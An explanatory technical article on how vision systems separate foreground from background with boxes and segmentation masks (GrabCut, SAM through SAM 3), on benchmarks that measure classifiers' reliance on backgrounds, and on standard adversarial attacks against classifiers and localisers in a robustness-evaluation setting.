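# Separating foreground from background in vision systems with boxes and masks, and attacks on the segmentation

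## Boxes, masks and adversarial inputs

An image classifier is a program that names what a photograph shows. It takes in every pixel, including many that usually belong to something other than the object in question. The foreground is the pixels that belong to the object the system has to recognise, and the background is the rest. To separate them, a system first finds the object, either by drawing a box round it or by marking its individual pixels with a mask, and then crops, blanks or replaces the background before the classifier runs. Engineers do this because the background can mislead a classifier, either by accident or because an attacker has tampered with it.

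*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) includes a photograph of a cow on a beach, with the top five labels that a commercial tagging service returned for it: "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". None of these labels is "cow", although the same service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for a cow on a pasture.

### What each kind of model returns

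For the beach photograph, a classifier returns one label for the whole image, or a score for every possible label. A detector returns bounding boxes, which are upright rectangles, each with a class and a confidence score. Two opposite corners define each box, and the survey *Prompt Engineering in Segment Anything Model* (2025) describes the same format for boxes given to a model as input. Even the tightest box around the cow includes some sand, because the cow's outline isn't rectangular.

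A segmenter returns a mask, a map of the image with a 1 at each foreground pixel and a 0 at each background pixel. In fixed-class segmentation, usually called semantic segmentation, the model gives every pixel one label from a set that its developers chose before training, such as cow, sand, water and sky. A semantic mask covers a category and may contain many objects (*SAMRefiner*, 2025), so two cows standing side by side end up in a single "cow" region. Instance segmentation produces a separate mask for each cow.

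In promptable segmentation, the model segments whatever a person or another program indicates with a prompt, rather than working from the fixed list. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the task together with Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM). A prompt can be any information that indicates what to segment, such as points, a rough box or mask, or free text. The model only has to return a "valid" mask, meaning a reasonable mask for at least one of the things the prompt could refer to. If someone clicks on the cow's ear, a mask of the ear, the head or the whole animal would be valid. This matters when a classifier sits downstream, since a valid mask of an ear is no use for recognising a cow.

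SAM and its successor SAM 2 return one object per prompt. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) also accepts short noun phrases and returns a mask of every matching object, so "cow" picks out all the cows on the beach. The latest release, Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), is a drop-in replacement that tracks objects in video faster.

The output of all these segmenters has to be converted into zeros and ones. *CoCo-SAM3* (2026), which builds on SAM 3, writes the model's output as a probability between 0 and 1 at each pixel, plus one score for the whole image that indicates whether the requested thing is present. Whoever builds the system picks a threshold, say 0.5, above which a pixel counts as foreground. They also have to decide what the system does when the requested thing is absent, such as when someone asks for "cow" and the image shows an empty beach.

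### Splitting the image

Write x for the image, m for the mask and ⊙ for multiplication pixel by pixel. Then

x = x⊙m + x⊙(1−m)

The first term is the cow on a black field. The second is the beach with a black hole in the shape of a cow. Separation keeps the first term and changes the second, which in general gives an edited image

x̃ = x⊙m + b⊙(1−m)

where b is whatever takes the background's place: black, a flat grey, a different photograph. A classifier expects a full grid of numbers, so blanking the background always means writing some other values over it, and the outline of the cow survives in the edit. A bounding box fits the same equation, with m equal to 1 everywhere inside the rectangle. Cropping goes further and discards the rows and columns outside the box.

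The whole system is then a chain:

image → localiser → box or mask → edited image → classifier

"Localiser" covers both detectors and segmenters, and a system can use the two in sequence. Mintun and colleagues give the example of a cat detector whose boxes serve as prompts for SAM, which turns each box into a mask. Converting a mask to a box needs no model, because the tight box is the smallest upright rectangle that contains all the mask's 1s. Researchers often skip the localiser and use an oracle mask, which comes from human annotation or is otherwise assumed to be correct and out of the attacker's reach. Oracle masks are useful for learning the best that separation could achieve, but they aren't available in deployment.

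The usual measure of a predicted mask's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels shared by the predicted and true masks divided by the number covered by either. Suppose a cow covers 600 pixels, the predicted mask covers 500, and 450 of those lie on the cow. The union is 600 + 500 − 450 = 650 pixels, so the IoU is 450/650, or about 0.69. Averaging IoU over classes or images gives the mean IoU (mIoU). For boxes, the same ratio determines whether a detection counts as correct; Beery and colleagues require an IoU of at least 0.5.

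IoU can give the same score to two different mistakes. A mask that covers 450 of the cow's 600 pixels and nothing else scores 450/600 = 0.75. A mask that covers the whole cow and 200 pixels of sand also scores 0.75, from 600/800. The first mask deprives the classifier of a quarter of the animal, perhaps including the head. The second keeps the whole animal but lets in some beach, which might contain a misleading texture or an attacker's pixels. A tight box around the same cow, 40 by 25 pixels, would contain 400 pixels of sand even if the detector were perfect.

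### Adversarial inputs

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a machine learning system err. The adversarial perturbation is the change that turns the original image into such an input. Researchers usually cap its size with a budget, ε. Under the most common measure, the ℓ∞ norm, ε is the most that any pixel value may change, and the set of all images within that limit is the ε-ball around the original. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets an attacker shift every colour value by up to 8, which a human viewer will hardly notice. Carlini and colleagues concede that this limit is a poor match for what real attackers do, but they defend it because it makes claims of robustness precise enough to refute, and because a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic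 conditions too.

The standard way to search the ball is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that works from gradients alone. One step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Here y is the correct label, and the loss L grows as the classifier's output gets worse. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would raise the loss. The attack moves every value by α in that direction, and the projection Π pulls back any value that has left the ball. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2. If it has reached 107 and the gradient is positive, the step takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes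 a version that starts from a random point in the ball and repeats the step many times. (The attack's name includes "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.) The same step can attack a segmenter if the loss measures the error in a mask.

PGD as described produces a perturbation for one image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, require the pattern to stay within a size limit and to change the predicted label of a randomly drawn image with at least a chosen probability. The attacker computes the pattern once and then only has to add it to each image.

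An adversarial patch can be plainly visible. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, replace a region of the image with no limit on how much its pixels change. They optimise the patch over many images, positions, sizes and rotations, so that an attacker can print it as a sticker and use it without having photographed the scene first. In a photo of a cow on sand, a correct mask removes a sticker lying on the sand but keeps one on the cow's flank, which then reaches the classifier.

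Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient in the PGD step. A black-box attacker lacks them, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision*, describe two alternatives. The attacker can query the model many times and adjust the perturbation according to its outputs, or build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target, which Akhtar and Mian (2018) call transferability in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, since, as *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) observes, anyone who can compute gradients can also ignore them and use only the loss. A model that is robust to white-box attacks is therefore also robust to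 black-box attacks, but the reverse does not hold. Secrecy offers little protection for the pipelines discussed here, because Meta publishes the weights of the SAM models. A company that keeps its classifier private but uses SAM unmodified as the localiser gives every attacker white-box access to the localiser.

An adaptive attack is built after the defence is complete and makes full use of what the attacker knows about it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that only the threat model may restrict the attack. The threat model is the defender's statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For a pipeline with a mask, it should specify which pixels the attacker can reach: the background only, one patch of limited size, or the entire image. An adaptive attack on such a pipeline has to target the localiser and the classifier together and be designed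 for the particular defence. A stock attack run with default settings against the classifier alone is therefore not adaptive, however strong it is.

The best-known defence that works by training is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on adversarial examples generated along the way. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x+δ, y) ]

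The inner maximum is an attack that finds the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss the most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the parameters θ to lower the average loss, E[…], on the attacked images. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and a model trained against a weak attack will not resist a stronger one. A certificate gives a stronger guarantee because it proves that no attack within stated limits, known or unknown, changes a given output.

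### Accident and attack

Protection from backgrounds that mislead by accident and protection from an attacker are separate purposes, and they need different evidence.

A classifier can come to depend on the background without any attacker, for example because its training photographs happened to show cows on grass. In this accidental case, testing it on photographs with unusual pairings of object and background is enough to show whether separation helps, as long as accuracy is measured separately for each combination. If 95 of 100 test cows stand on grass and the other five on a beach, a classifier that gets only the grass cows right has an overall accuracy of 95% but a worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the combination where it does worst) of zero.

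Counting errors on a random sample does not show how well a system withstands an attacker. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker searches for the failure deliberately, often using the gradient. Evidence of robustness therefore has to come from a determined attempt to break the system with an adaptive attack, or from a certificate. Only a certificate rules out attacks that nobody has tried.

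A vision system needs separate tests for unusual backgrounds and adversarial inputs. A pipeline that correctly labels every cow on a beach can still misclassify an image when an attacker adds a sticker. Withstanding every perturbation of size 8 doesn't ensure that a classifier will recognize a cow on a beach either, because replacing grass with sand changes the pixels by far more than 8.

If m in the equation for the edited image is an oracle mask and b is fixed in advance, an attacker who changes only background pixels cannot change x̃ or the classifier's output. The defence against that attacker is complete. In a working pipeline, however, a segmenter computes m from the whole image, including the sand, so perturbing the sand can alter the mask and everything downstream. If the segmenter marks a wave instead of the cow, the classifier receives a picture of a wave, and its own robustness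 doesn't help. The same thing happens without an attacker if cows on beaches were rare in the segmenter's training data. A classifier that depends on a mask at prediction time therefore inherits the weaknesses of the model that made the mask. A ragged edge round the cow may well leave the label unchanged, so not every mask error matters. But when Tramèr and colleagues examined defences with many components, they found that breaking one or two was often enough to defeat the whole defence, and the localiser is an obvious place to start in this pipeline.

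## Measuring how much a model relies on the background

A localiser takes computing time and gives an attacker a second model to attack, so it makes sense to first measure how much the classifier relies on the background. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't measure this when most of the test photographs show objects against their usual backgrounds. A useful test shows the classifier objects without their usual backgrounds and counts the additional errors.

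### Swapping the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built such a test from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. They sorted part of it into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), each with 5,045 training images and 450 test images, and named the result ImageNet-9. Random guessing among the nine classes would score 11%.

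They then made seven edited versions of the photographs. Two need only a bounding box, which ImageNet's annotators had already drawn. Only-BG-B paints the box black, and Only-BG-T fills it with copies of the largest strip of background outside it. Xiao and colleagues avoided learned inpainting models because such a model might have learned that a gap on a flower usually contains an insect. The other five need the object's outline, which came from GrabCut, an older algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings without a neural network. No-FG blackens the object, leaving its silhouette, and Only-FG blackens the background. The last three paste the object onto a background from another photograph. That photograph shows the same class in Mixed-Same and a random class in Mixed-Rand. In Mixed-Next it always shows the next class in the list, so every object of one class gets a background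 from the same wrong class.

The main measure is the background gap:

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Both sets contain pasted objects. The background still points to the right class in Mixed-Same, whereas in Mixed-Rand it carries no information about the label. Xiao and colleagues report these accuracies for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, after two kinds of training:

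| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes only |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Only-BG-T | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The two networks perform almost equally well on the original photographs, but one has a gap more than twice as large as the other's. If the gap were measured from Original instead of Mixed-Same, the drops to Mixed-Rand would be 19.9 and 20.7 points, and the networks would look alike. Part of that drop comes from the editing, which leaves rough edges and traces of the old background. Mixed-Same images have the same flaws, so measuring from them helps separate the effect of the background from the effect of the editing.

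Across the architectures Xiao and colleagues tried, the gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. Finer labels narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and more training images had no noticeable effect.

Background-only accuracy is easier to misread. Networks trained only on backgrounds labelled roughly 40 to 50% of the original photographs correctly, so backgrounds do carry information, but a normal classifier may not use it when the object is in view. Some of the score also comes from information about the object that leaks into the background-only images. A network trained only on foregrounds still labelled about 23% of these images correctly, apparently because the size of the filled box reveals the size of the object.

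Xiao and colleagues also looked for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier give the background's class instead of the object's. A single insect background made it label 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. The backgrounds came from other photographs, with no computed perturbation added. Because the 87.5% comes from a search for the worst case, trying more backgrounds could only raise it. The figure matters if somebody else can choose where the object appears, but it is little help in estimating how often a camera in a field will misclassify objects.

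### Averages that hide a failure

The background gap averages over all classes and backgrounds, so a severe failure on one rare combination can vanish inside it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds that makes this failure easy to see. They cut birds out of a collection of bird photographs using human-made masks and pasted them onto scenes from another collection. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and lakes, and the land scenes are forests. In training, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its expected background. *ExMap* (2024) lists the resulting group sizes, which add up to 4,795 images:

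| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that recognised everything except waterbirds on land would lose only 56 of these images and score 98.8%.

In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues divided each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds, so that the rare groups had enough images to measure. They calculated average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set. A ResNet-50 with standard training reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Stopping training early lowered the average by only 3.5 points, to 93.8%, but cut worst-group accuracy to 6.7%.

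The same breakdown is useful for a model that never trained on Waterbirds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% of those on land.

Worst-group accuracy requires someone to label the background of every test image, and it covers only the groups that person thought of. It is also noisy when a group is small. With 56 test images in a group and a true accuracy of 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way, so a five-point difference between two models would be weak evidence that one is better.

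### Unedited photographs

Images made by pasting birds onto backgrounds look artificial. To test CLIP models on real scenes, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife sightings. They took the latest 300 to 800 photographs for each species, discarded unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the classes in which its accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. In each class, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the "hard" group. The dataset, CounterAnimal, covers 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

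CLIP needs no further training for this test. It compares the image with the phrase "A photo of" followed by each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names and picks the closest match. The model used in the selection recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees.

The selection inflates the drop for that model, since Wang and colleagues kept the classes on which it did badly. The other CLIP models are fairer evidence, and they all lost accuracy. Across the 21 versions listed, including the one used for selection, the drop ranged from 9.4 to 30.2 points. Networks trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that CLIP models aren't generally more robust. That conclusion depends on which model's mistakes were used to build the test. *From What to How* (2025) used a different set of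 misleading images and found CLIP more robust to such cues than linear classifiers.

A more serious objection is that an animal in an unusual place may be harder to recognise. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, checked this by cutting out the animals and placing them on grey. If the background had caused the whole difference between easy and hard photographs, the difference should have disappeared. For one large CLIP model, it fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. They chose each mask using the true label, which no deployed system can do, but this is acceptable in a diagnostic test. On their result, less than half of the CounterAnimal drop is due to the background. Anyone who compares usual and unusual scenes in their own photographs should run the same check before blaming the background.

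### Noise in one region at a time

A different approach leaves the scene in place and damages one part of it. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected masks for about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, a dataset they named RIVAL10. With m as the mask and n as random noise, they made two versions of each test image:

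noisy foreground = clip(x + n⊙m)

noisy background = clip(x + n⊙(1−m))

Clipping keeps the pixel values in their valid range. They repeated this ten times at each of seven noise levels and combined the two accuracies, a_fg under foreground noise and a_bg under background noise, into the relative foreground sensitivity:

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here ā is the mean of the two accuracies, and the denominator is the largest difference possible for that mean. RFS runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. A classifier that scores 80% under background noise and 60% under foreground noise has a mean of 0.7 and an RFS of 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. With scores of 60% and 40%, the same 20-point difference gives an RFS of only 0.2, because the largest possible difference for a mean of 0.5 is 1.

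Models were on average more sensitive to the foreground. Unexpectedly, adversarial training gave ResNets the lowest RFS of any group. Xiao and colleagues had also found that it didn't help with the background gap. Hardening a classifier against small perturbations may therefore make it rely more on the background, so the measurement is worth repeating afterwards.

The object's class also mattered a great deal. For ships, models were often more sensitive to noise in the background than to noise on the ship, and heatmaps of influential pixels highlighted water and coasts. In an extreme case from *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), noise on a background region cut ResNet-50's accuracy on a set of loggerhead turtle photographs from 96.9% to 23.1%. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models and found that they partly share these weaknesses. The per-class gaps of two models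 correlated at 0.69 on average, which is a good reason to report results class by class.

Adding noise to the foreground or background shows which region a model is sensitive to, but it doesn't pair an object with a conflicting background. It therefore complements tests with swapped backgrounds, which can show whether the model will classify a cow on sand as a camel.

### Where recent models stand

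Newer models do well on the original ImageNet-9 test, but a good score there is weak evidence that the background no longer matters. Rubinstein and colleagues report 91.9% on Mixed-Rand for a large CLIP model, against about 76% for the ResNet-50s of 2020. The CLIP model's background gap can't be more than 8.1 points, because Mixed-Same accuracy can't exceed 100%. But the same model scored 17.6% on the background portion of ImageNet-D, a harder benchmark, and 68.0% after they removed the background with masks chosen by the true label.

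Larger models and better training data both seem to reduce reliance on the background. Wang and colleagues found that, among models trained on one large web dataset, the CounterAnimal drop shrank from 20.0 points for a smaller version to 10.6 for the largest. A mid-sized model lost 9.4 points when trained on a carefully filtered collection and 16.0 when trained on a less filtered one. More data of the same quality made little difference.

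There is less evidence for vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) tested two of them on whole scenes and on single objects with the background masked out. LLaVA's object accuracy rose from 62% to 71% without the background, while InternVL's fell from 91% to 76%. The comparison has no equivalent of Mixed-Same, so some of InternVL's loss may come from the unnatural look of a masked image. Even so, the models responded in opposite directions, so a builder can't assume that a result for one vision-language model applies to another.

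The wording of a question can give away the answer, so a background test of a vision-language model should also include a condition without the image, a control that a plain classifier doesn't need. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) runs eleven models with and without the image to find out how much they get right from the text alone.

Other recent benchmarks improve on the design. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) places each of 33 classes on every one of its generated backgrounds, so no class is tied to a particular background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) modifies CounterAnimal to test what a model learns during adaptation. In training, two similar animals each appear on only one background, and most of the test images swap the backgrounds. This test is more relevant for someone about to fine-tune a model on a small, one-sided set of photographs.

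### When the background is good evidence

A large gap doesn't by itself mean a model is defective. People also use context, for example to infer that a brown smudge in a pasture is probably a cow. Xiao and colleagues point out that the background may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted.

They tried to determine whether the background helped or hurt a network on each image by comparing its answers on the original photograph, the object with a random background, and the background alone. The network needed the background in about 35% of the photographs, meaning it was right on the original but wrong with the random background. The background misled it in only 3%, meaning it was wrong on the original and on the background alone but right with the random background. On photographs like these, removing the background would hurt that network far more often than it would help.

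But the 35% reflects what that network learned to use more than what the task requires. The network scored 86.0% on original photographs and 63.2% on objects against black. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network only on objects against black, it scored 84.2% on such images, nearly matching the first network's score on full scenes, so the object alone must contain most of the information needed. The amount of retraining required depends on the model. When Moayeri and colleagues kept the features frozen and retrained only the last layer on images with grey backgrounds, vision transformers (networks that process an image as a set of patches) kept their accuracy, but ResNets didn't.

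Whether to separate then depends on how often unusual backgrounds will turn up. Take a classifier for nine farm animals with these **invented** results:

| Test (invented numbers) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95% |
| Background only | 40% |
| Mixed-Same | 90% |
| Mixed-Rand | 72% |
| Object on black, same classifier | 75% |
| Object on black, retrained classifier | 88% |

The background gap is 90 − 72 = 18 points. The editing doesn't explain this gap, so the classifier does rely on the background. If the gap carries over to unedited photographs, accuracy should be about 95 − 18 = 77% where the background is unrelated to the animal. Blanking the background without retraining would give 75%, which is worse even for those photographs.

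With retraining, the choice is less obvious and depends on q, the share of photographs with unrelated backgrounds. The original classifier's overall accuracy is (95 − 18q)%, which falls below the retrained classifier's 88% only when q exceeds 7/18, or about 39%. If one photograph in ten has an unrelated background, separation lowers overall accuracy from 93.2% to 88% but raises accuracy on those photographs from 77% to 88%. A farmer counting cows in a pasture should therefore leave the background in, but someone who has to find a cow that has strayed onto a beach has good reason to remove the background, provided that the localiser isolates the cow as reliably as the masks in the test did.

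## Producing a mask and checking its quality

In deployment, no annotator outlines the cow, so a localiser has to find it from the photograph. Some localisers need only the image, while others also need a list of classes, a box, a click or a phrase. This choice affects accuracy and also limits where a localiser can be used. If the system's job is to identify the animal in a photograph, it can't start by prompting a segmenter with "cow", because that presupposes the answer.

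### Boxes and colour models

The simplest region is a detector's box. A conventional detector scores many candidate rectangles for each class on its list and discards those that largely overlap a higher-scoring one. Annotators can draw training boxes much faster than outlines. A box also tends to keep thin parts such as a tail, because it only has to reach the tip, while a mask has to trace the whole length. The amount of background in a box depends on the object's shape. A stick 140 pixels long and 10 wide, lying at 45 degrees, fills only about an eighth of its tight box.

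GrabCut, which Rother, Kolmogorov and Blake published in 2004, turns a box into a mask without any training. (Xiao and colleagues used it to cut out the objects in ImageNet-9.) It treats every pixel outside the box as background and every pixel inside as undecided. It then fits two colour models, one for the foreground and one for the background, each a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions. At the start, the foreground model covers everything in the box, including the sand. The algorithm then looks for the mask m with the lowest cost:

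E(m) = Σᵢ −log p(xᵢ | mᵢ) + γ Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ [mᵢ ≠ mⱼ] · exp(−β‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²)

Here xᵢ and mᵢ are the colour and the mask value of pixel i. The first sum penalises each pixel whose colour is unlikely under the model for its side of the mask. The second penalises each pair of neighbouring pixels that the outline separates, and the penalty is high if their colours are alike. The constant γ sets the weight of the outline penalty, and β sets its sensitivity to contrast. Suppose a brown pixel has a probability density of 0.020 under the foreground model and 0.005 under the background model. With natural logarithms, its penalties are 3.9 and 5.3, so it joins the foreground unless that raises the outline penalty by more than 1.4.

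A box of 100 by 100 pixels allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different masks, far too many to try. GrabCut instead treats the image as a network that links every pixel to its neighbours and to two extra nodes, one for foreground and one for background. Each link has a weight, and the minimum cut is the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal separates the two extra nodes. This cut gives the best mask for the current colour models, and standard algorithms find it exactly. GrabCut then refits the colour models to the new mask and cuts again until the mask stops changing.

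The method works for any kind of object, but it uses only colour and contrast. If a brown cow stands on brown sand, the two models have almost the same colours, and the cut may follow a shadow instead of the cow's outline. In a photo editor, the user can correct this with a few brush strokes, but in an unattended pipeline there is nobody to correct it.

### Masks without a prompt

Fixation prediction, which estimates where people will look in a photograph, doesn't need a box. DeepGaze II, which Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge introduced in 2016, takes features from VGG-19, an object-recognition network, and uses a small additional network to combine them into one value per location. It then smooths the resulting map, adds a general preference for the centre of the image and scales the values so that they sum to 1.

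Keeping only the pixels above a threshold turns the map into a mask. A threshold of 0.5 would normally keep nothing, since a probability spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives each pixel about 0.00002. Keeping the top fifth of the pixels avoids that problem, but the mask then has the same area whether the cow is near or far away. People also tend to look at faces, so the mask is often a blob around the head, which may be enough to recognise a cow but doesn't trace its outline.

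Salient object detection is meant to mark the whole of whatever object stands out most in an image. Developers train a segmenter on photographs in which annotators have outlined that object, and the model returns a foreground probability for each pixel. This suits product photographs with one obvious subject. On a beach, however, a red parasol may stand out more than a brown cow, and the model may mark the parasol because nothing specifies that the cow is the target. It may also mark something as foreground on an empty beach.

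### Instance segmentation and SAM

Mask R-CNN, a widely used instance segmentation model from 2017, detects boxes, predicts a 28-by-28-cell mask inside each, and stretches the mask to fit the box. In a box 280 pixels wide, each cell covers 10 pixels, so a tail 4 pixels wide can be missing from the mask. The model also segments only the classes in its training data. This hardly matters for a factory that sorts twenty known parts, where a small model trained on those parts may be enough.

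SAM works without a class list. Its developers divided it into three components, so that the expensive one runs only once per image:

1. **The image encoder** is a large vision transformer. It takes the photograph at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and produces a grid of 64 by 64 cells, with 256 numbers for each. The prompt plays no part at this stage.
2. **The prompt encoder** turns a click into a vector that combines its position with a learned code for "include" or "exclude". A box becomes two vectors, one for each of two opposite corners. A rough mask passes through a few convolutional layers, and the model adds the result to the image grid.
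3. **The mask decoder** lets the prompt vectors, a few learned output vectors and the image grid exchange information. It then enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 and derives a set of weights w from an output vector. If fⱼ is the list of features at location j, the score there is w·fⱼ, and a positive score means foreground.

Each location in the decoder's grid corresponds to a block of 4 by 4 pixels in the encoder's input. This is much finer than a mask of 28 by 28 cells stretched over a large object, but still too coarse to capture a whisker.

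A click on the cow's ear could mean the ear or the whole cow, so the decoder can return three masks, each with a predicted IoU. The model makes these predictions without the true mask, so the highest-scoring mask may still cover only the ear. A box around the whole cow removes most of the ambiguity, but the original SAM needs to be given that box and can't work it out from the word "cow". As *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) points out, it could locate objects from points and boxes but had no representation of concepts described in text.

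### Memory in SAM 2

SAM 2 extends the method to video, so that one prompt on one frame is enough to follow an object. The image encoder processes each new frame once. A memory encoder then combines the frame's features with its predicted mask and stores the result in a memory bank. The bank also holds a compact vector for the object, called an object pointer. On the next frame, an attention module uses these memories to adjust the new features, and the decoder predicts the mask. Carion and colleagues describe another output that estimates whether the object is visible, which matters when the cow walks behind a hut.

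SAM 2's memory makes masks more consistent from frame to frame, but it can preserve a mistake. If the mask slips from a cow to its shadow, the shadow enters the memory and influences the following frames. A single photograph has no earlier frames, so SAM 2 handles it much like SAM with a newer encoder.

### Phrase prompts in SAM 3

SAM 3, which Carion and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, has about 850 million parameters, of which roughly 450 million belong to the image encoder and 300 million to the text encoder. Meta first trained these two encoders together on 5.4 billion pairs of images and texts. For the prompt "cow", the model then works as follows:

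1. The two encoders turn the photograph and the phrase into vectors.
2. A fusion encoder adjusts the image features according to the phrase.
3. A decoder uses 200 learned vectors, called object queries, to propose objects. Each query yields a box and a score for how well the object matches the phrase.
4. An additional vector, the presence token, yields one probability for the whole image that it contains a cow anywhere.
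5. A segmentation head produces a mask for each proposed object, as well as one combined mask of all "cow" pixels.

The final score of query i is a product:

p(i matches "cow") = p(i matches "cow" | a cow is present) · p(a cow is present)

If a query locates the cow with a score of 0.9 but the presence probability is only 0.4, the product is 0.36. With a threshold of 0.5, the system returns no mask, even though it has located the cow. When the builder has independent grounds for assuming that the object is there, the code can set the presence probability to 1, as Carion and colleagues suggest for counting tasks. Otherwise, the presence probability helps prevent the system from returning a mask when the image shows a beach with no cow.

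Carion and colleagues separated the two factors because recognising an object benefits from context across the whole image, while locating it is a local task. This is a concern for anyone who wants to remove misleading backgrounds, because if the presence token relies on context, a beach might lower the probability of "cow" just as it can mislead a classifier. This is an inference from the design, not a measured effect, but testing a given pipeline on cows in unusual places would show whether it happens there.

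Training SAM 3 on "hard negatives" improved its score for detecting whether a concept is present more than adding the presence token did. Hard negatives are phrases for things that are absent from the image but for which an earlier SAM 3 had returned masks. With 30 of them per image, the presence score, which runs from −1 to 1, rose from 0.44 to 0.68. In a controlled comparison, adding the presence token raised the presence score from 0.77 to 0.82, while the score for locating objects fell from 65.4 to 63.4.

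A box around one cow selects only that cow in SAM and SAM 2, but in SAM 3's concept mode the box serves as an example, and the model returns every similar object. Someone who replaces SAM 2 with SAM 3 and keeps the same boxes could therefore get every cow in the image, unless the code calls the older single-object mode.

For video, SAM 3 adds a tracker based on SAM 2's memory. On every frame, the detector looks for cows while the tracker carries the existing masks forward, and the system matches the two sets by their overlap. It can delay its output by 15 frames, about half a second, and drop new objects that the detector confirms in fewer than half of those frames. It also periodically replaces the tracker's masks with confident new detections, which limits how long a mask can drift.

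### Current scores

On a collection of 37 datasets, Carion and colleagues compared the three generations with simulated clicks and measured the mean IoU in percent:

| Model | 1 click | 3 clicks | 5 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM (largest version) | 58.5 | 77.0 | 82.1 |
| SAM 2.1 (large version) | 66.4 | 80.3 | 84.3 |
| SAM 3 | 66.1 | 81.3 | 85.1 |

SAM 3 is hardly better than SAM 2.1 here, and SAM 2.1 ran more than twice as fast. A builder who already has reliable clicks has little reason to switch, because SAM 3's main advantage is that it accepts phrases as prompts.

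To measure performance with phrases, Carion and colleagues use cgF1, which multiplies a score for finding and outlining the objects by the presence score described above. It counts only predictions with a confidence above 0.5, as a deployed system would. On SA-Co/Gold, the main part of their benchmark, SAM 3 scored 54.1. The strongest alternative, which used boxes from the open-vocabulary detector OWLv2 to prompt the original SAM, scored 24.6, and human annotators scored 72.8.

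SAM 3's lead over OWLv2 is probably smaller on other images, because SAM 3's training data came from the same annotation process as the benchmark. On LVIS, an older collection with more than a thousand classes, SAM 3 reached an average precision of 48.5 without training on it, compared with an earlier best of 38.5. Average precision combines missed objects and false detections over all confidence thresholds. For box detection on COCO, a standard collection with 80 common classes, SAM 3 scored 56.4, compared with 55.6 for LLMDet, a competing detector. A phrase-driven model is therefore most useful for objects outside the usual class lists.

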